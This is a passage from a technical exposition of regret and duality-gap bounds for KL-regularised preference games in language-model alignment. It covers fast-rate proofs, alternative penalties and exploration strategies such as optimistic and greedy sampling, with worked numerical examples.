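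Leaving out the KL penalties gives a different gap. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines the regularised and unregularised gaps separately, and each is zero only at its own equilibrium. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that π⋆ wins at least half the time against every policy if the KL terms are negligible. The KL terms are not negligible in the circle at η = 6, where always answering C beats π⋆ about 56% of the time. There, π⋆ has a regularised gap of zero but an unregularised gap of 0.063, only slightly below the reference policy's 0.067.

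Lee and colleagues show that a policy's unregularised gap is at most its regularised gap plus D/η, where D is the largest possible divergence from the reference policy. In the circle D is about 1.6, so at η = 6 the extra term is 0.27, far more than the actual difference. Over T rounds the extra term adds up to DT/η, which is small only if η is large. But the fast-rate regret bound that they convert contains the factor e^η, which grows quickly with η. They prove that no choice of η, even one that depends on T, makes the converted bound grow as slowly as T^(1−γ) for any γ > 0. The conversion therefore cannot recover even the slow √T rate for the unregularised game.

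### Four kinds of regret

Defining regret also requires choosing between one opponent for all rounds and a new best response in each round. Lee and colleagues combine this with the choice between one player and two to define four regrets. Player 1's policy in round t is π_t, and player 2's is ρ_t.

| Regret | Definition |
|---|---|
| Max-best-response | Σₜ max over π of [1/2 − J(π_t, π)] |
| Max-Nash | max over π of Σₜ [1/2 − J(π_t, π)] |
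| Average-best-response | Σₜ max over π, ρ of [J(π, ρ_t) − J(π_t, ρ)] |
| Average-Nash | max over π, ρ of Σₜ [J(π, ρ_t) − J(π_t, ρ)] |

Max-best-response regret is the sum of one-sided gaps. It is never smaller than max-Nash regret, because an opponent who can change policy every round does at least as well as one who cannot.

Max-best-response regret can be large even when max-Nash regret is zero. Suppose that, in the circle without penalties, a learner cycles through answers A, B and C, one per round, for 300 rounds. Every fixed opponent wins half the time on average, so max-Nash regret is zero. An opponent that switches to the best response each round wins with probability two-thirds, so max-best-response regret is 50. A logarithmic bound on max-best-response regret implies one on max-Nash regret, but not the reverse. Lee and colleagues trace average-Nash regret to work by Freund and Schapire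 in 1999, and much of the later research on learning in games also uses it. Low regret in that sense does not by itself give the results sought here.

| Work | What its main guarantees bound |
|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, first version | two-sided gap offline, one-sided gap online |
| Ye and colleagues, conference version | one-sided gap |
| Wu and colleagues | max-best-response regret online, one-sided gap offline |
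| Lee and colleagues | max-best-response regret, online |
| Zhang and colleagues | two-sided gap offline, with payoffs in [−1, 1] |
| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* | two-sided gap of a single policy |

All of these use the regularised game. If both players use a policy with a one-sided gap of 0.01, the two-sided gap is 0.02, or 0.04 on Zhang and colleagues' payoff scale.

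### Averaging policies

A learner with low regret can produce an approximate equilibrium by averaging its policies. Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of π₁, …, π_T at random and answers with it. Against any fixed opponent, π̄ wins exactly as often as the T policies do on average. Because the KL divergence is convex, π̄ also pays a penalty no larger than their average penalty. Its payoff against that opponent is therefore at least the average of theirs. This holds for every opponent, including the most damaging one, so

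Gap(π̄) ≤ (max-Nash regret)/T ≤ (max-best-response regret)/T.

Lee and colleagues state the result for the two-sided gap, which adds a factor of 2, and prove a similar result for the average regrets. If the max-best-response regret is 14 after a million rounds, the averaged policy has a one-sided gap of at most 0.000014.

In the 300-round example, the average policy is exactly the equilibrium, but every policy the learner played has a gap of 1/6. Low max-best-response regret rules this out because the regret is the sum of the policies' gaps, so at least one policy must have a gap no larger than the regret divided by T, the number of rounds. Having a single good policy is an advantage for language models, since running the average policy would mean storing all T models.

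Although a regret bound can be converted into a guarantee for a learner's final policy, the reverse is not true, because a learner can play bad policies for many rounds to gather data and still finish with a good one.

### The first guarantees

The results below come from the conference version of Ye and colleagues' paper, which uses the win probability as the payoff instead of the log-odds. In the acknowledgements, they thank two researchers for finding a technical gap in the first version. They assume that the learner has a list of N candidate preference functions, one of which is correct, and can compute the equilibrium of any candidate game exactly.

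Their offline algorithm is pessimistic:

1. Fit P̂ to the n comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate whose predictions on the dataset are close enough to those of P̂. With high probability, the true preference function is among them.
3. Score each policy by its payoff against the worst combination of an opponent and a remaining candidate, and return the policy with the highest score.

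With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy has

Gap(π̂) ≤ 4 · √(2C · log(N/δ)/n).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of two errors over all candidates and opponents. The numerator is a candidate's squared error, relative to P̂, in predicting how often π⋆ beats an opponent. The denominator is the candidate's average squared error on pairs like those in the dataset. With N = 1,000, C = 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 16 million comparisons, and at most 0.001 after about 1.6 billion.

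Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models. They cite an earlier RLHF experiment in which the trained policy made responses, on average, more than e²⁵ times as likely as the starting policy did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which could have supplied training data for the other. They therefore consider online learning, in which the learner can collect comparisons where it needs them.

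Their online algorithm works in batches. In each batch, a main agent plays the equilibrium of the current estimated game, with no bonus for uncertainty. A second policy, the enhancer, is the opponent against which the main agent's estimated win probability is most uncertain. The learner collects m comparisons between the two and updates its estimate. The number of batches T is about twice the eluder coefficient, a relative of the eluder dimension, and each batch contains

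m = 18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons. With high probability, the main agent has a gap of at most ε in at least one batch, and the learner uses a validation set to pick the best policy. With T = 20, ε = 0.01 and the same N and δ as before, each batch needs about 49 million comparisons. Wu and colleagues note that this result implies regret of order √T, where T now counts single comparisons.

Ye and colleagues also tested a practical approximation on a 7-billion-parameter model. They used a trained preference model in place of human judges, and the best of four sampled responses in place of the enhancer's response. After three iterations, the model beat one trained offline 78% of the time. This supports collecting data online, but the experiment did not measure how the gap shrinks with the number of comparisons.

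### Where the proof loses the fast rate

Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the pessimistic proof as a sum of five terms. Let J be the true payoff and L a pessimistic payoff that, with high probability, is no larger than J for any pair of policies. The learner returns π̂, the policy with the best worst case under L. The proof uses three opponents:

- u is the best response to π̂ in the true game.
- v is the best response to π̂ in the pessimistic game.
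- w is the best response to π⋆ in the pessimistic game.

The gap of π̂ is J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π̂, u), which equals the sum of the terms in this table.

| Term | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π⋆, w) | at most 0 | π⋆ is the most damaging opponent for π⋆ in the true game |
| J(π⋆, w) − L(π⋆, w) | at least 0 | L is no larger than J |
| L(π⋆, w) − L(π̂, v) | at most 0 | π̂ has the best worst case under L |
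| L(π̂, v) − L(π̂, u) | at most 0 | v is the most damaging opponent for π̂ under L |
| L(π̂, u) − J(π̂, u) | at most 0 | L is no larger than J |

The proof drops the four terms that cannot be positive and bounds the gap by J(π⋆, w) − L(π⋆, w). The KL penalties cancel in this difference because both payoffs involve the same two policies. The difference is therefore the average amount by which the pessimistic estimate understates π⋆'s chance of beating w. This amount is linear in the estimation error, which is of order 1/√n, so the bound is also of order 1/√n.

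One of the dropped terms, J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π⋆, w), equals −KL(w‖π⋆)/η by the best-response identity. It is negative whenever estimation error makes w differ from π⋆, so it could offset part of the remaining error. Replacing it with zero discards the strong convexity that the penalty provides. Earlier single-learner proofs lost the fast rate in much the same way.

Ye and colleagues did keep one such term in their bound for a variant of the offline algorithm that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated payoff. The bound is a slow-rate term minus KL(π⋆‖π̂)/η. In the first version, they used the KL term to show that π̂ is close to π⋆, but not to improve the rate.

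Their offline bound also could not be fast for a simpler reason. It depends on η only through the effect of π⋆ on C, so it applies equally when the penalty is negligible, and the slow rate is unavoidable in that case.

None of this shows that the slow rate is necessary when there is a penalty. Ye and colleagues proved upper bounds on the gap but no matching lower bound for a fixed η. The two-response game already suggested that a better rate was possible, because its gap equals a single learner's loss, which is proportional to the square of the error when the error is small.

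That example has no cycles, so it left open whether cyclic preferences also allow a fast rate. Wu and colleagues proved in October 2025 that they do. Lee and colleagues later used only strong convexity and skew-symmetry to bound the gap by the squared estimation error.

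## Why can the duality gap be quadratic in the estimation error?

An opponent who copies the learner's policy always ties, however wrong the learner's estimates are. To exploit an estimation error, the opponent has to play differently. The possible gain is proportional to both the error and the distance between the two policies, while the KL penalty grows with the square of that distance. When the error is small, the opponent's best distance is therefore proportional to the error, so the total gain, which is the duality gap, is proportional to the error squared. Lee and colleagues gave a proof along these lines that needs no formula for the best response.

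### The proof for one prompt

Let M be the skew-symmetric table of preference margins, M(a, b) = P(a beats b) − 1/2, as in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025). The learner's estimated table M̂ is also skew-symmetric if the learner estimates one margin for each pair of responses and negates it to get the reverse margin. The error Δ = M̂ − M is then skew-symmetric too.

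For two policies, π₁ᵀMπ₂ denotes the average margin when π₁ plays π₂. The payoff of the game is

J(π₁, π₂) = 1/2 + π₁ᵀMπ₂ − KL(π₁‖π₀)/η + KL(π₂‖π₀)/η,

and the payoff Ĵ of the estimated game has M̂ in place of M. The proof uses five more symbols:

- π̂ is the equilibrium policy of the estimated game, which the learner plays.
- π̃ is the opponent's best response to π̂ in the true game.
- X = 1/2 − J(π̂, π̃) is the duality gap of π̂.
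- D = ‖π̃ − π̂‖₁ is the distance between the two policies, found by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is at most 2.
- e is the largest entry of Δᵀπ̂ in absolute value. It is the learner's worst error in estimating how often π̂ beats any single response.

The argument has four steps.

1. In the estimated game, π̂ secures at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π̃. So Ĵ(π̂, π̃) ≥ 1/2, and therefore X ≤ Ĵ(π̂, π̃) − J(π̂, π̃) = π̂ᵀΔπ̃. The KL penalties cancel.
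2. Skew-symmetry implies that π̂ᵀΔπ̂ = 0, because the error for a against b cancels the error for b against a. Subtracting this zero gives X ≤ π̂ᵀΔ(π̃ − π̂) ≤ e·D.
3. X is also what an opponent who copies π̂ gains by switching to π̃. As a function of the opponent's policy, the payoff is a linear term plus a KL divergence divided by η. This function is strongly convex: at distance D from its minimum, it exceeds the minimum by at least D²/(2η). Hence D² ≤ 2ηX.
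4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives X ≤ e·√(2ηX). Dividing by √X and squaring gives **X ≤ 2ηe²**.

Lee and colleagues call the inequality in step 4 self-bounding because the gap appears on both sides. If the gap is small, the best response must be close to π̂, so it can exploit only a small part of the error.

Errors in estimated win rates shrink like 1/√n, so a bound that is quadratic in the error shrinks at the faster rate of 1/n. Suppose one of two responses wins 70% of the time. After 2,100 comparisons, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 0.01, and after 210,000 it has a standard error of 0.001. If e is about as large as the standard error and η = 1, the bound on the gap falls from 0.0002 to 0.000002.

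Whether the preferences are transitive plays no part in any step, because cyclic preferences are skew-symmetric too.

### What fails without each ingredient

Step 1 assumes that the learner has solved the estimated game, whose value is 1/2. If the learner stops computing early and π̂ secures only 1/2 − δ in that game, the same algebra gives X ≤ 2δ + 2ηe². Errors in solving the game therefore add linearly to the gap, and only the statistical error is squared.

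Step 2 relies on skew-symmetry. Suppose the learner estimates P(A beats B) and P(B beats A) separately and overestimates both by 0.05. If π̂ gives A and B probability 1/3 each, then π̂ᵀΔπ̂ is about 0.011 instead of zero. This term is proportional to the error, so the proof as written would leave a slow-rate term in the bound. Pessimistic estimates cause the same problem.

This cancellation also occurs in zero-sum games with general payoffs, where swapping the players need not flip the payoff's sign. Zhang and colleagues stack the two players' policies into one long vector, so that the payoffs form a larger matrix that is always skew-symmetric. In a preference game, the learner needs only one policy.

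Step 3 relies on the penalty. Without it, the best response can be far from π̂ however small the error is, and the proof gives only X ≤ e. This bound comes directly from step 1, since π̂ᵀΔπ̃ is an average of the entries of Δᵀπ̂. It holds for every η and is smaller than 2ηe² when e > 1/(2η).

Unpenalised games lose the fast rate partly because of the algorithm used. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies a learner who faces an arbitrary opponent and sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff in each round. Nash regret is the learner's total shortfall from the game's value. Zhang cites a 2025 result by Maiti and colleagues that always playing the equilibrium of the estimated game can lead to regret of order √T after T rounds, even in a fixed game with two actions per player. Zhang's algorithm instead adjusts its policy to the actions it observes,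 and its regret is of order log²T in every fixed finite game. However, the constant in that bound depends on the payoff matrix in an unspecified way. The bound X ≤ 2ηe² has the same constant for every preference table, and it applies to a learner who plays the estimated equilibrium.

### The opponent stays fixed

The proof fixes π̂ and analyses only how an opponent would respond to it. Because it never compares π̂ with the true equilibrium π⋆, it avoids the feedback between the two players' policies.

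For the KL penalty, the best-response formula makes this explicit and provides a check on the result. Since π̂ is a best response to itself in the estimated game, and π̃ is a best response to it in the true game,

π̂(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · P̂(a beats π̂)) and π̃(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π̂)).

Both policies respond to the same fixed opponent. They differ only because one uses estimated win rates and the other uses true ones, exactly as a single learner's policy differs from the optimal policy because of errors in the reward. The gap is KL(π̂‖π̃)/η. Zhang and colleagues use a standard inequality for two policies written in this exponential form: their KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. Here that difference is at most ηe, so

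X ≤ (1/η) · (ηe)²/2 = ηe²/2.

Step 1 of the four-step proof discards a term that can tighten the bound by a factor of four. In the estimated game, an opponent's best response to π̂ is π̂ itself, so by strong convexity, switching to π̃ lowers the opponent's payoff by at least D²/(2η). Keeping this term gives X ≤ eD − D²/(2η). The right-hand side is largest when D = ηe, where it equals ηe²/2, a quarter of the original bound. The argument also works for other strongly convex penalties, but it requires an exact solution of the estimated game.

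When ηe is small, the gap is close to

(η/2) · (average of [P̂(a beats π̂) − P(a beats π̂)]² over responses a from π̂).

The single-learner loss has the same form, with the variance of the reward error in place of the average square. In the game, the variance of the error equals its average square under π̂, because skew-symmetry makes the average error zero.

### A cycle with one wrong win rate

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and that the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. By symmetry, the true equilibrium is also uniform, with or without the penalty. The learner's estimates of two of the win rates are exact, but it estimates that A beats B 80% of the time.

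At η = 1, solving the estimated game numerically gives a policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.3434, 0.3216 and 0.3349. The opponent's best response to this policy in the true game plays them with probabilities 0.3324, 0.3328 and 0.3348, and the gap is 0.00037. If the learner instead believes that A beats B 75% of the time, which halves the error, the gap falls to 0.000092, about a quarter of its previous size.

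Without the penalty, the equilibrium of the estimated game gives A and B probability 2/7 each and C probability 3/7. An opponent who always answers B then wins about 52.9% of the time, so the gap is 0.029. With the smaller error, the probabilities are 4/13, 4/13 and 5/13, and the gap is 0.015. Halving the error only roughly halves the gap. In both cases the gap equals e, so the bound X ≤ e cannot be improved in general.

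| Policy and measure | Win rate wrong by 0.10 | Win rate wrong by 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised equilibrium, penalised gap | 0.00037 | 0.000092 | 4.0 |
| Penalised equilibrium, gap without penalties | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 2.0 |
| Unpenalised equilibrium, gap without penalties | 0.029 | 0.015 | 1.9 |

The middle row shows the gaps, measured without the penalty, for the policies that the learner plays with the penalty. These gaps are much smaller than those in the bottom row, but they still only halve when the error halves, so the quadratic improvement appears only when the gap is measured with the penalty. The gaps in the middle row are also small because the uniform reference policy happens to be the equilibrium of the game without penalties. A different reference policy would add a loss that no amount of data could remove.

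The example also shows how loose the proof is. With the larger error, e = 0.0343 and D = 0.0222.

| Quantity at η = 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| The gap X | 0.00037 |
| Bound after step 1, π̂ᵀΔπ̃ | 0.00074 |
| Bound after step 2, e·D | 0.00076 |
| Sharper bound, ηe²/2 | 0.00059 |
| Final bound, 2ηe² | 0.0024 |

The final bound is about six times the gap. Most of the excess comes from step 1, which loses a factor of two. Solving the self-bounding inequality then squares that factor. Step 2 loses very little here because the opponent shifts probability almost entirely between A and B, the two responses the error concerns.

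### Lee and colleagues' theorem

With many responses, a learner cannot estimate every pair separately. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that a known vector of d features, φ(a), describes each response, and that

P(a beats b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)).

Here Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix, and the link function μ converts a score into a win probability. It is increasing and satisfies μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, so the two responses' win probabilities sum to 1. With the logistic link, μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the score is the log-odds of winning. The model is called bilinear because the score is linear in each response's features. Unlike a linear reward, it can represent cyclic preferences. If each of the three responses in the example has its own feature and μ(z) = 1/2 + z, then Θ is the table M.

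The theorem allows any strongly convex penalty. Let m be the penalty's strong-convexity constant, meaning that the penalty rises above each of its tangents by at least m/2 times the squared distance, with distance defined in the same way as D. For KL, m = 1. (Lee and colleagues write this constant as 1/β.) Let L be an upper bound on the slope of μ and on the size of its second derivative, and let Q be the average of ‖(Θ̂ − Θ)φ(a)‖² over prompts and over responses a from π̂. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the equilibrium policy π̂ of any skew-symmetric estimate Θ̂ satisfies

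Gap(π̂) ≤ L · min{ (2Lη/m + 1) · Q, √Q + Q/2 }.

The first expression is the fast-rate bound, because Q is a squared error. The second does not depend on η and gives the slow rate when the penalty is weak. For the logistic link, L = 1/4, so with a KL penalty the first expression is (η/8 + 1/4) · Q. The paper uses the theorem to prove polylogarithmic regret.

The proof follows the same four steps, with one addition for the link function. An error in the score changes the win probability through the slope of μ and, to a lesser extent, through its curvature. The slope is the same at z and −z, so the slope term changes sign when the responses are swapped and averages to zero when π̂ plays itself. Steps 2 and 3 then apply to the slope term. The curvature term is proportional to the squared error, so the proof bounds it directly, which produces the "+1" in the theorem.

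We can avoid the "+1" by applying the four steps to the error in the win probabilities, P̂ − P. This error is skew-symmetric for any link and is at most L times the error in the score, so the steps give Gap(π̂) ≤ 2L²ηQ/m, with no curvature term.

The theorem is looser than the one-prompt bound because it uses Q. Q squares the errors before averaging them over the learner's responses, while e averages them first. Q also adds up the squared errors over feature directions, while e takes only the worst response. In the example, Q is 0.0067 and the theorem bounds the gap by 0.020, about 50 times its actual value. But a learner can bound Q with standard tools for estimating Θ. Both Q and e depend on π̂, which the learner does not know before seeing the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is stable, which lets them replace π̂ with π⋆ in the error term. This replacement matters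 for offline learning.

Lemma 3.4, the supporting result for step 3, contains a misprint. For a KL penalty, it is printed as X ≥ D/(2η), but D should be squared. The gap in the example is 0.00037, which satisfies the squared bound of 0.00025 but not the printed bound of 0.011. The appendix proves the squared version and the theorem uses it, so the misprint does not affect the result. The paper also gives 1 as the maximum of the distance D, although D can reach 2. The second part of the theorem is still correct, because bounding the slope term directly, without using D, gives the same constant.

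Earlier proofs for logistic bandits also used self-bounding inequalities, but they controlled the errors through self-concordance, which limits how quickly a function's curvature can change. Lee and colleagues instead rely on the strong convexity of the penalty.

### Penalties other than KL

Wu and colleagues' earlier proof of fast rates for preference games depends on the exponential formula for KL best responses, but practitioners have reasons to use other penalties. Lee and colleagues mention the χ² divergence, which can reduce over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and sums of KL divergences from several reference models, which can make a policy's responses more diverse. *RSPO* (2025) examines the choice of penalty in self-play training of language models, but Lee and colleagues write that formulations with general penalties had lacked rigorous statistical guarantees.

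Their theorem gives a quadratic bound for any strongly convex penalty, because the four-step proof uses only the penalty's strong convexity. If the strong convexity constant is m, the bound is X ≤ 2ηe²/m. The gap in the example is also quadratic when the penalty is half the sum of squared differences between π and π₀, which is unrelated to KL. With η = 1 again, the gap is about 0.0011 when the estimated win rate is wrong by 0.10, and about 0.00027 when it is wrong by 0.05.

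*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared penalty in a preference game that selects the best AI agents for a given task. A squared penalty allows zero probabilities at equilibrium, whereas a KL penalty gives a positive probability to every response that the reference policy can give. The paper can therefore treat the agents with positive probability as the winners. It also adds a term for the cost of deploying each agent, which leaves the strong convexity unchanged. A quadratic bound helps only if the estimation error shrinks. A simple estimate of the payoffs can be biased when the data omit some comparisons, so Ma and colleagues correct for this before solving the game.

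The constant m can differ enormously between penalties:

| Penalty | Strong-convexity constant m |
|---|---|
| KL(π‖π₀) | 1 |
| Half the χ² divergence, Σₐ (π(a) − π₀(a))²/(2π₀(a)) | 1 |
| Negative entropy, Σₐ π(a) log π(a) | 1 |
| Half the squared difference, Σₐ (π(a) − π₀(a))²/2 | 1/K for an even number K of responses |
| KL(π₀‖π), the forward KL divergence | of the order of the smallest probability in π₀ |

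For the squared penalty, m is small when there are many responses, because many tiny changes to a policy can add up to a large total change while their squares add up to very little. A language model can give a huge number of responses to a prompt, so the bound for this penalty may be useless for language models even though its rate is fast. Measuring policy changes in Euclidean distance instead gives m = 1, but then e must be replaced by the square root of the sum of squared errors over all responses, which may also be large.

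For the forward KL divergence, the constant comes from *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. If the reference policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, the bound on the gap is about a million times larger than for ordinary KL. Lee and colleagues' theorem covers general f-divergences, including forward KL, but its bound for forward KL includes this large factor. For a single learner, the forward-KL paper avoids the factor with a different self-bounding argument. That argument needs pessimistic estimates, which are not skew-symmetric, so it does not carry over directly to the four-step proof.

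Zhao and colleagues also attribute the single-learner fast rate mainly to strong convexity, but they distinguish strong convexity of the divergence from strong convexity of the function f that defines it. An f-divergence applies f to the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) and averages the result under π₀. The KL divergence is strongly convex in the policy, but its f(x) = x log x is not strongly convex, because its curvature falls toward zero as x grows. For χ², both the divergence and f are strongly convex. The game proof needs only strong convexity of the divergence, whereas Zhao and colleagues' offline result without any coverage condition needs the stronger condition that f is strongly convex.

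A penalty that is convex but not strongly convex can give a rate between the slow and fast ones. Suppose that moving a distance D from the minimum raises the objective by only D⁴/η. Step 3 then gives D⁴ ≤ ηX, and combining this with step 2 gives X ≤ η^(1/3) · e^(4/3). If e is of order 1/√n, the bound on the gap is of order n^(−2/3).

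## How fast can a learner find the equilibrium by asking for comparisons?

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can keep its total regret polylogarithmic in the number of rounds, even when preferences are cyclic. Several algorithms published since October 2025 achieve this with the same basic loop. In round t, the learner fits an estimate P̂ to all past comparisons and computes the equilibrium policy π̂_t of the estimated game. The total regret is the sum of the gaps of these policies over all rounds. The learner then asks a judge to compare two responses, one of which normally comes from π̂_t. The algorithms differ mainly in where they get the other response.

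That choice matters because the quadratic gap bound depends on the learner's worst error in estimating how often π̂_t beats any single response. The learner therefore needs information about responses that π̂_t may almost never give.

Suppose there are two responses, η = 20, and the reference policy gives B with probability e^(−10), or about 0.000045. B always beats A, so the true equilibrium gives each response about half the time. The learner starts by estimating that A always beats B, so its estimated equilibrium gives B with a probability of about two in a billion and has a gap of 0.035. A single comparison of A with B would correct the mistake, but the average wait for one depends on where the second response comes from.

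| Source of the second response | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|
| π̂_t itself | 240 million |
| The reference policy | 22,000 |
| An optimistic best response to π̂_t | at most about 2 |
| A policy that gives A and B equally often | 2 |
| The response about which the learner is most uncertain | 1 |

The algorithms below use the last four sources.

### Optimistic best responses

Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, propose an algorithm called Optimistic Matrix Game (OMG). It works for any zero-sum game with KL penalties, so the payoffs need not be skew-symmetric and the players may have different reference policies. The main assumption is that each action pair's payoff is a linear function of k known features, with unknown weights. (The paper writes d for k.) The learner observes noisy payoffs. A preference game fits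 this description if the payoff is the preference margin, because one comparison gives a noisy observation of it.

Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the weights to past observations by regularised least squares.
2. Compute the equilibrium policies μ_t and ν_t of the estimated game.
3. Give every pair of actions a bonus, which is larger when the learner has seen few pairs with similar features. With high probability, the bonus is at least as large as the error in the pair's estimated payoff.
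4. Add the bonuses to the payoffs and compute player 1's best response μ̃_t to ν_t. Then subtract the bonuses from the original estimates and compute player 2's best response ν̃_t to μ_t.
5. Observe one payoff with μ̃_t playing ν_t, and another with μ_t playing ν̃_t.

In a preference game whose features change sign when the responses are swapped, μ_t and ν_t are the same policy, and so are μ̃_t and ν̃_t. Both observations then compare a response from the estimated equilibrium with one from its optimistic best response, so they provide the same kind of information.

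The bonuses strongly affect which responses the learner tries. If a response's average bonus against π̂_t is 0.3 and η = 6, the bonus multiplies that response's weight in the best-response formula by e^1.8, or about 6. In the opening example, B's inflated win rate is at least its true win rate, so the optimistic policy produces B about half the time or more.

Nayak and colleagues define regret as the sum of the two-sided gaps of (μ_t, ν_t). They prove that, with high probability, it is at most of order

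min{ηk² log²T, k√T log T}.

The bonuses do not depend on η, so the same algorithm satisfies both bounds. The first bound is smaller when the penalty is strong enough. Even with a penalty, the best earlier guarantee for this model was of order k√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The equilibrium has no closed form, but the proof doesn't require one. It fixes player 2's policy ν_t and compares three policies for player 1: μ_t, the best response to ν_t under the estimated payoffs; μ̃_t, the best response under the inflated payoffs; and the best response under the true payoffs. All three have the same exponential form and differ only in the payoffs in the exponent. Player 2's KL penalty is the same in every comparison, so it cancels. As Nayak and colleagues put it, ν_t becomes part of the environment, and player 1 faces a bandit problem.

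What player 1 could gain by switching from μ_t to the true best response is the sum of two differences: the payoff of the true best response minus that of μ̃_t, and the payoff of μ̃_t minus that of μ_t. In both differences, the inflated payoffs are at least as large as the payoffs they are compared with. The error therefore has a constant sign, and the argument for optimism with a single learner shows that the average squared error is largest under μ̃_t. Adding the two differences gives

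player 1's possible gain ≤ 5η · (average squared bonus when μ̃_t plays ν_t).

The learner observes a payoff from this pair of policies, so a large bonus now leads to smaller bonuses later. Without μ̃_t, the error would be averaged under some policy between μ_t and the true best response, from which the learner would have no data. The same argument applies to player 2, using the other observation.

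The last step is to add up the squared bonuses. Each is a multiplier of order k log T times a squared length that measures how unfamiliar the pair's features are. Over T rounds, the squared lengths add up to order k log T, which gives ηk² log²T in total. Earlier proofs added up the bonuses without squaring them, and that sum grows like √T.

The number k can be large. With K responses to one prompt and unrelated win rates, k is K(K − 1)/2, so k² is 9 for three responses and about 24.5 million for 100. The theorem also covers only a single payoff table, meaning a single prompt, although the paper's multi-step algorithm allows a random starting state.

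### The reference policy as the opponent

Wu and colleagues apply greedy sampling to a game, without bonuses. In each round, the learner draws the first response from π̂_t and the second from the reference policy π₀. After the judge picks a winner, the learner refits the preferences by maximum likelihood and computes the next equilibrium.

Like Ye and colleagues, they assume a list of N candidate preference functions that includes the true one. With E denoting the eluder dimension for pairs of responses, their theorem states that the regret, measured by one-sided gaps, is of order

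e^η · E · log(NT).

Greedy sampling works because the best-response formula implies that every equilibrium or best-response policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under π₀. An opponent therefore cannot exploit π̂_t with responses that π₀ never gives. Comparisons with responses from π₀ eventually reveal everything an opponent could use, so the learner needs no separate exploration. Without the penalty, the ratio of the two probabilities could be arbitrarily large, because the best-response policy might always choose a response that π₀ almost never gives.

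The factor e^η in the theorem is smaller than the one in the proof. The last line of the proof has the factor

4η · e^(3η) · (4η² · e^(6η) + 1),

which grows like e^(9η), apart from powers of η. It is about 130,000 at η = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁴ at η = 3. Since total regret cannot exceed T, the proved bound at η = 1 is informative only when T is more than 130,000 times E log(NT). Lee and colleagues also cite the result with e^(9η). The factor is this large because the proof compares policies that face two different opponents, π̂_t and its best response, and then repeatedly replaces other policies with π₀. Each replacement adds a power of e^η.

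Holding the opponent fixed, as in the proof of the quadratic gap bound, leads to a much smaller factor. The single-learner bound then gives

Gap(π̂_t) ≤ η · (average of [P̂(a beats π̂_t) − P(a beats π̂_t)]²),

where a comes from a policy between π̂_t and its true best response. This policy gives no response more than e^η times as often as π₀ does, so averaging over responses from π₀ instead costs a factor of at most e^η. What remains is at most the average squared error on pairs with one response from π₀ and one from π̂_t, which are exactly the pairs that the learner compares. The regret is then of order η · e^η · E · log(NT). This is the stated bound with an extra factor of η, and ηe^η is only about 60 at η = 3.

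Wu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the extra dependence on η is fundamental. The opening example shows that, with this sampling rule, regret must grow exponentially with η in some cases. If π₀ gives B with probability e^(−η/2) and the learner starts with the wrong estimate, it waits about e^(η/2) rounds for its first informative comparison. The gap in each of those rounds is about (log 2)/η, so the wait alone adds regret of about 760 at η = 20 and about 8.4 million at η = 40.

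This regret also does not include the quality of the second response. In the circle of three responses at η = 6, the reference policy has a gap of about 0.005. Counting player 2's gaps too would add about 5,000 to the regret over a million rounds, so the total would grow linearly. This matters if the comparisons come from real users, who see both responses.

### A simulation with six responses

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in a small simulation with η = 1, and repeated the experiment five times. Each of the six possible responses was represented by a random vector of five numbers, and each round used a new random prompt vector. A random table of 125 parameters determined the win rates.

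The researchers compared greedy sampling with a simplified version of Ye and colleagues' optimistic method. Computing that method's enhancer policy took too much computation, so the simplified version drew one or three candidate responses from the learner's own policy and used the best as the second response. Regret grew at a similar rate under all the methods. Greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret, which the researchers attribute to a worse constant. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3.

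The simulation was a mild test. At η = 1, no relevant policy gives a response more than 2.7 times as often as π₀, so long waits like the one in the opening example cannot occur. The win rates were also close to even. The simulation used random numbers between 0 and 1 for all 125 parameters, and a rough calculation suggests that the resulting win rates typically differ from 50% by only about two percentage points. The results are consistent with the theorem's prediction about growth in T, but they provide little evidence about large η.

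The simulation also had to compute equilibria. The researchers did this by repeatedly updating the policy with the best-response formula, and they report that this converged in their experiments. It does not always converge. For example, in the circle of three responses with a uniform reference policy, the iterates spiral away from the equilibrium once η exceeds about 10.4.

### A policy that covers every feature

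Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming that the learner has a suitable exploration policy ρ. In their bilinear model, each response has d features and the matrix Θ is unknown. The policy must produce responses whose features vary in every direction, meaning that their average squared component along any unit vector is at least C_min > 0.

With d unrelated responses, each with its own feature, a policy that gives them equally often has C_min = 1/d. No policy can have a larger C_min, because feature vectors have length at most 1, so 1/C_min is always at least d. It can be much larger. If the reference policy served as ρ in the opening example, 1/C_min would be about 22,000, which would reintroduce the exponential factor.

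Their version of greedy sampling takes the first response from π̂_t and the second from ρ. For the logistic link and a KL penalty, the regret from one-sided gaps is at most of order

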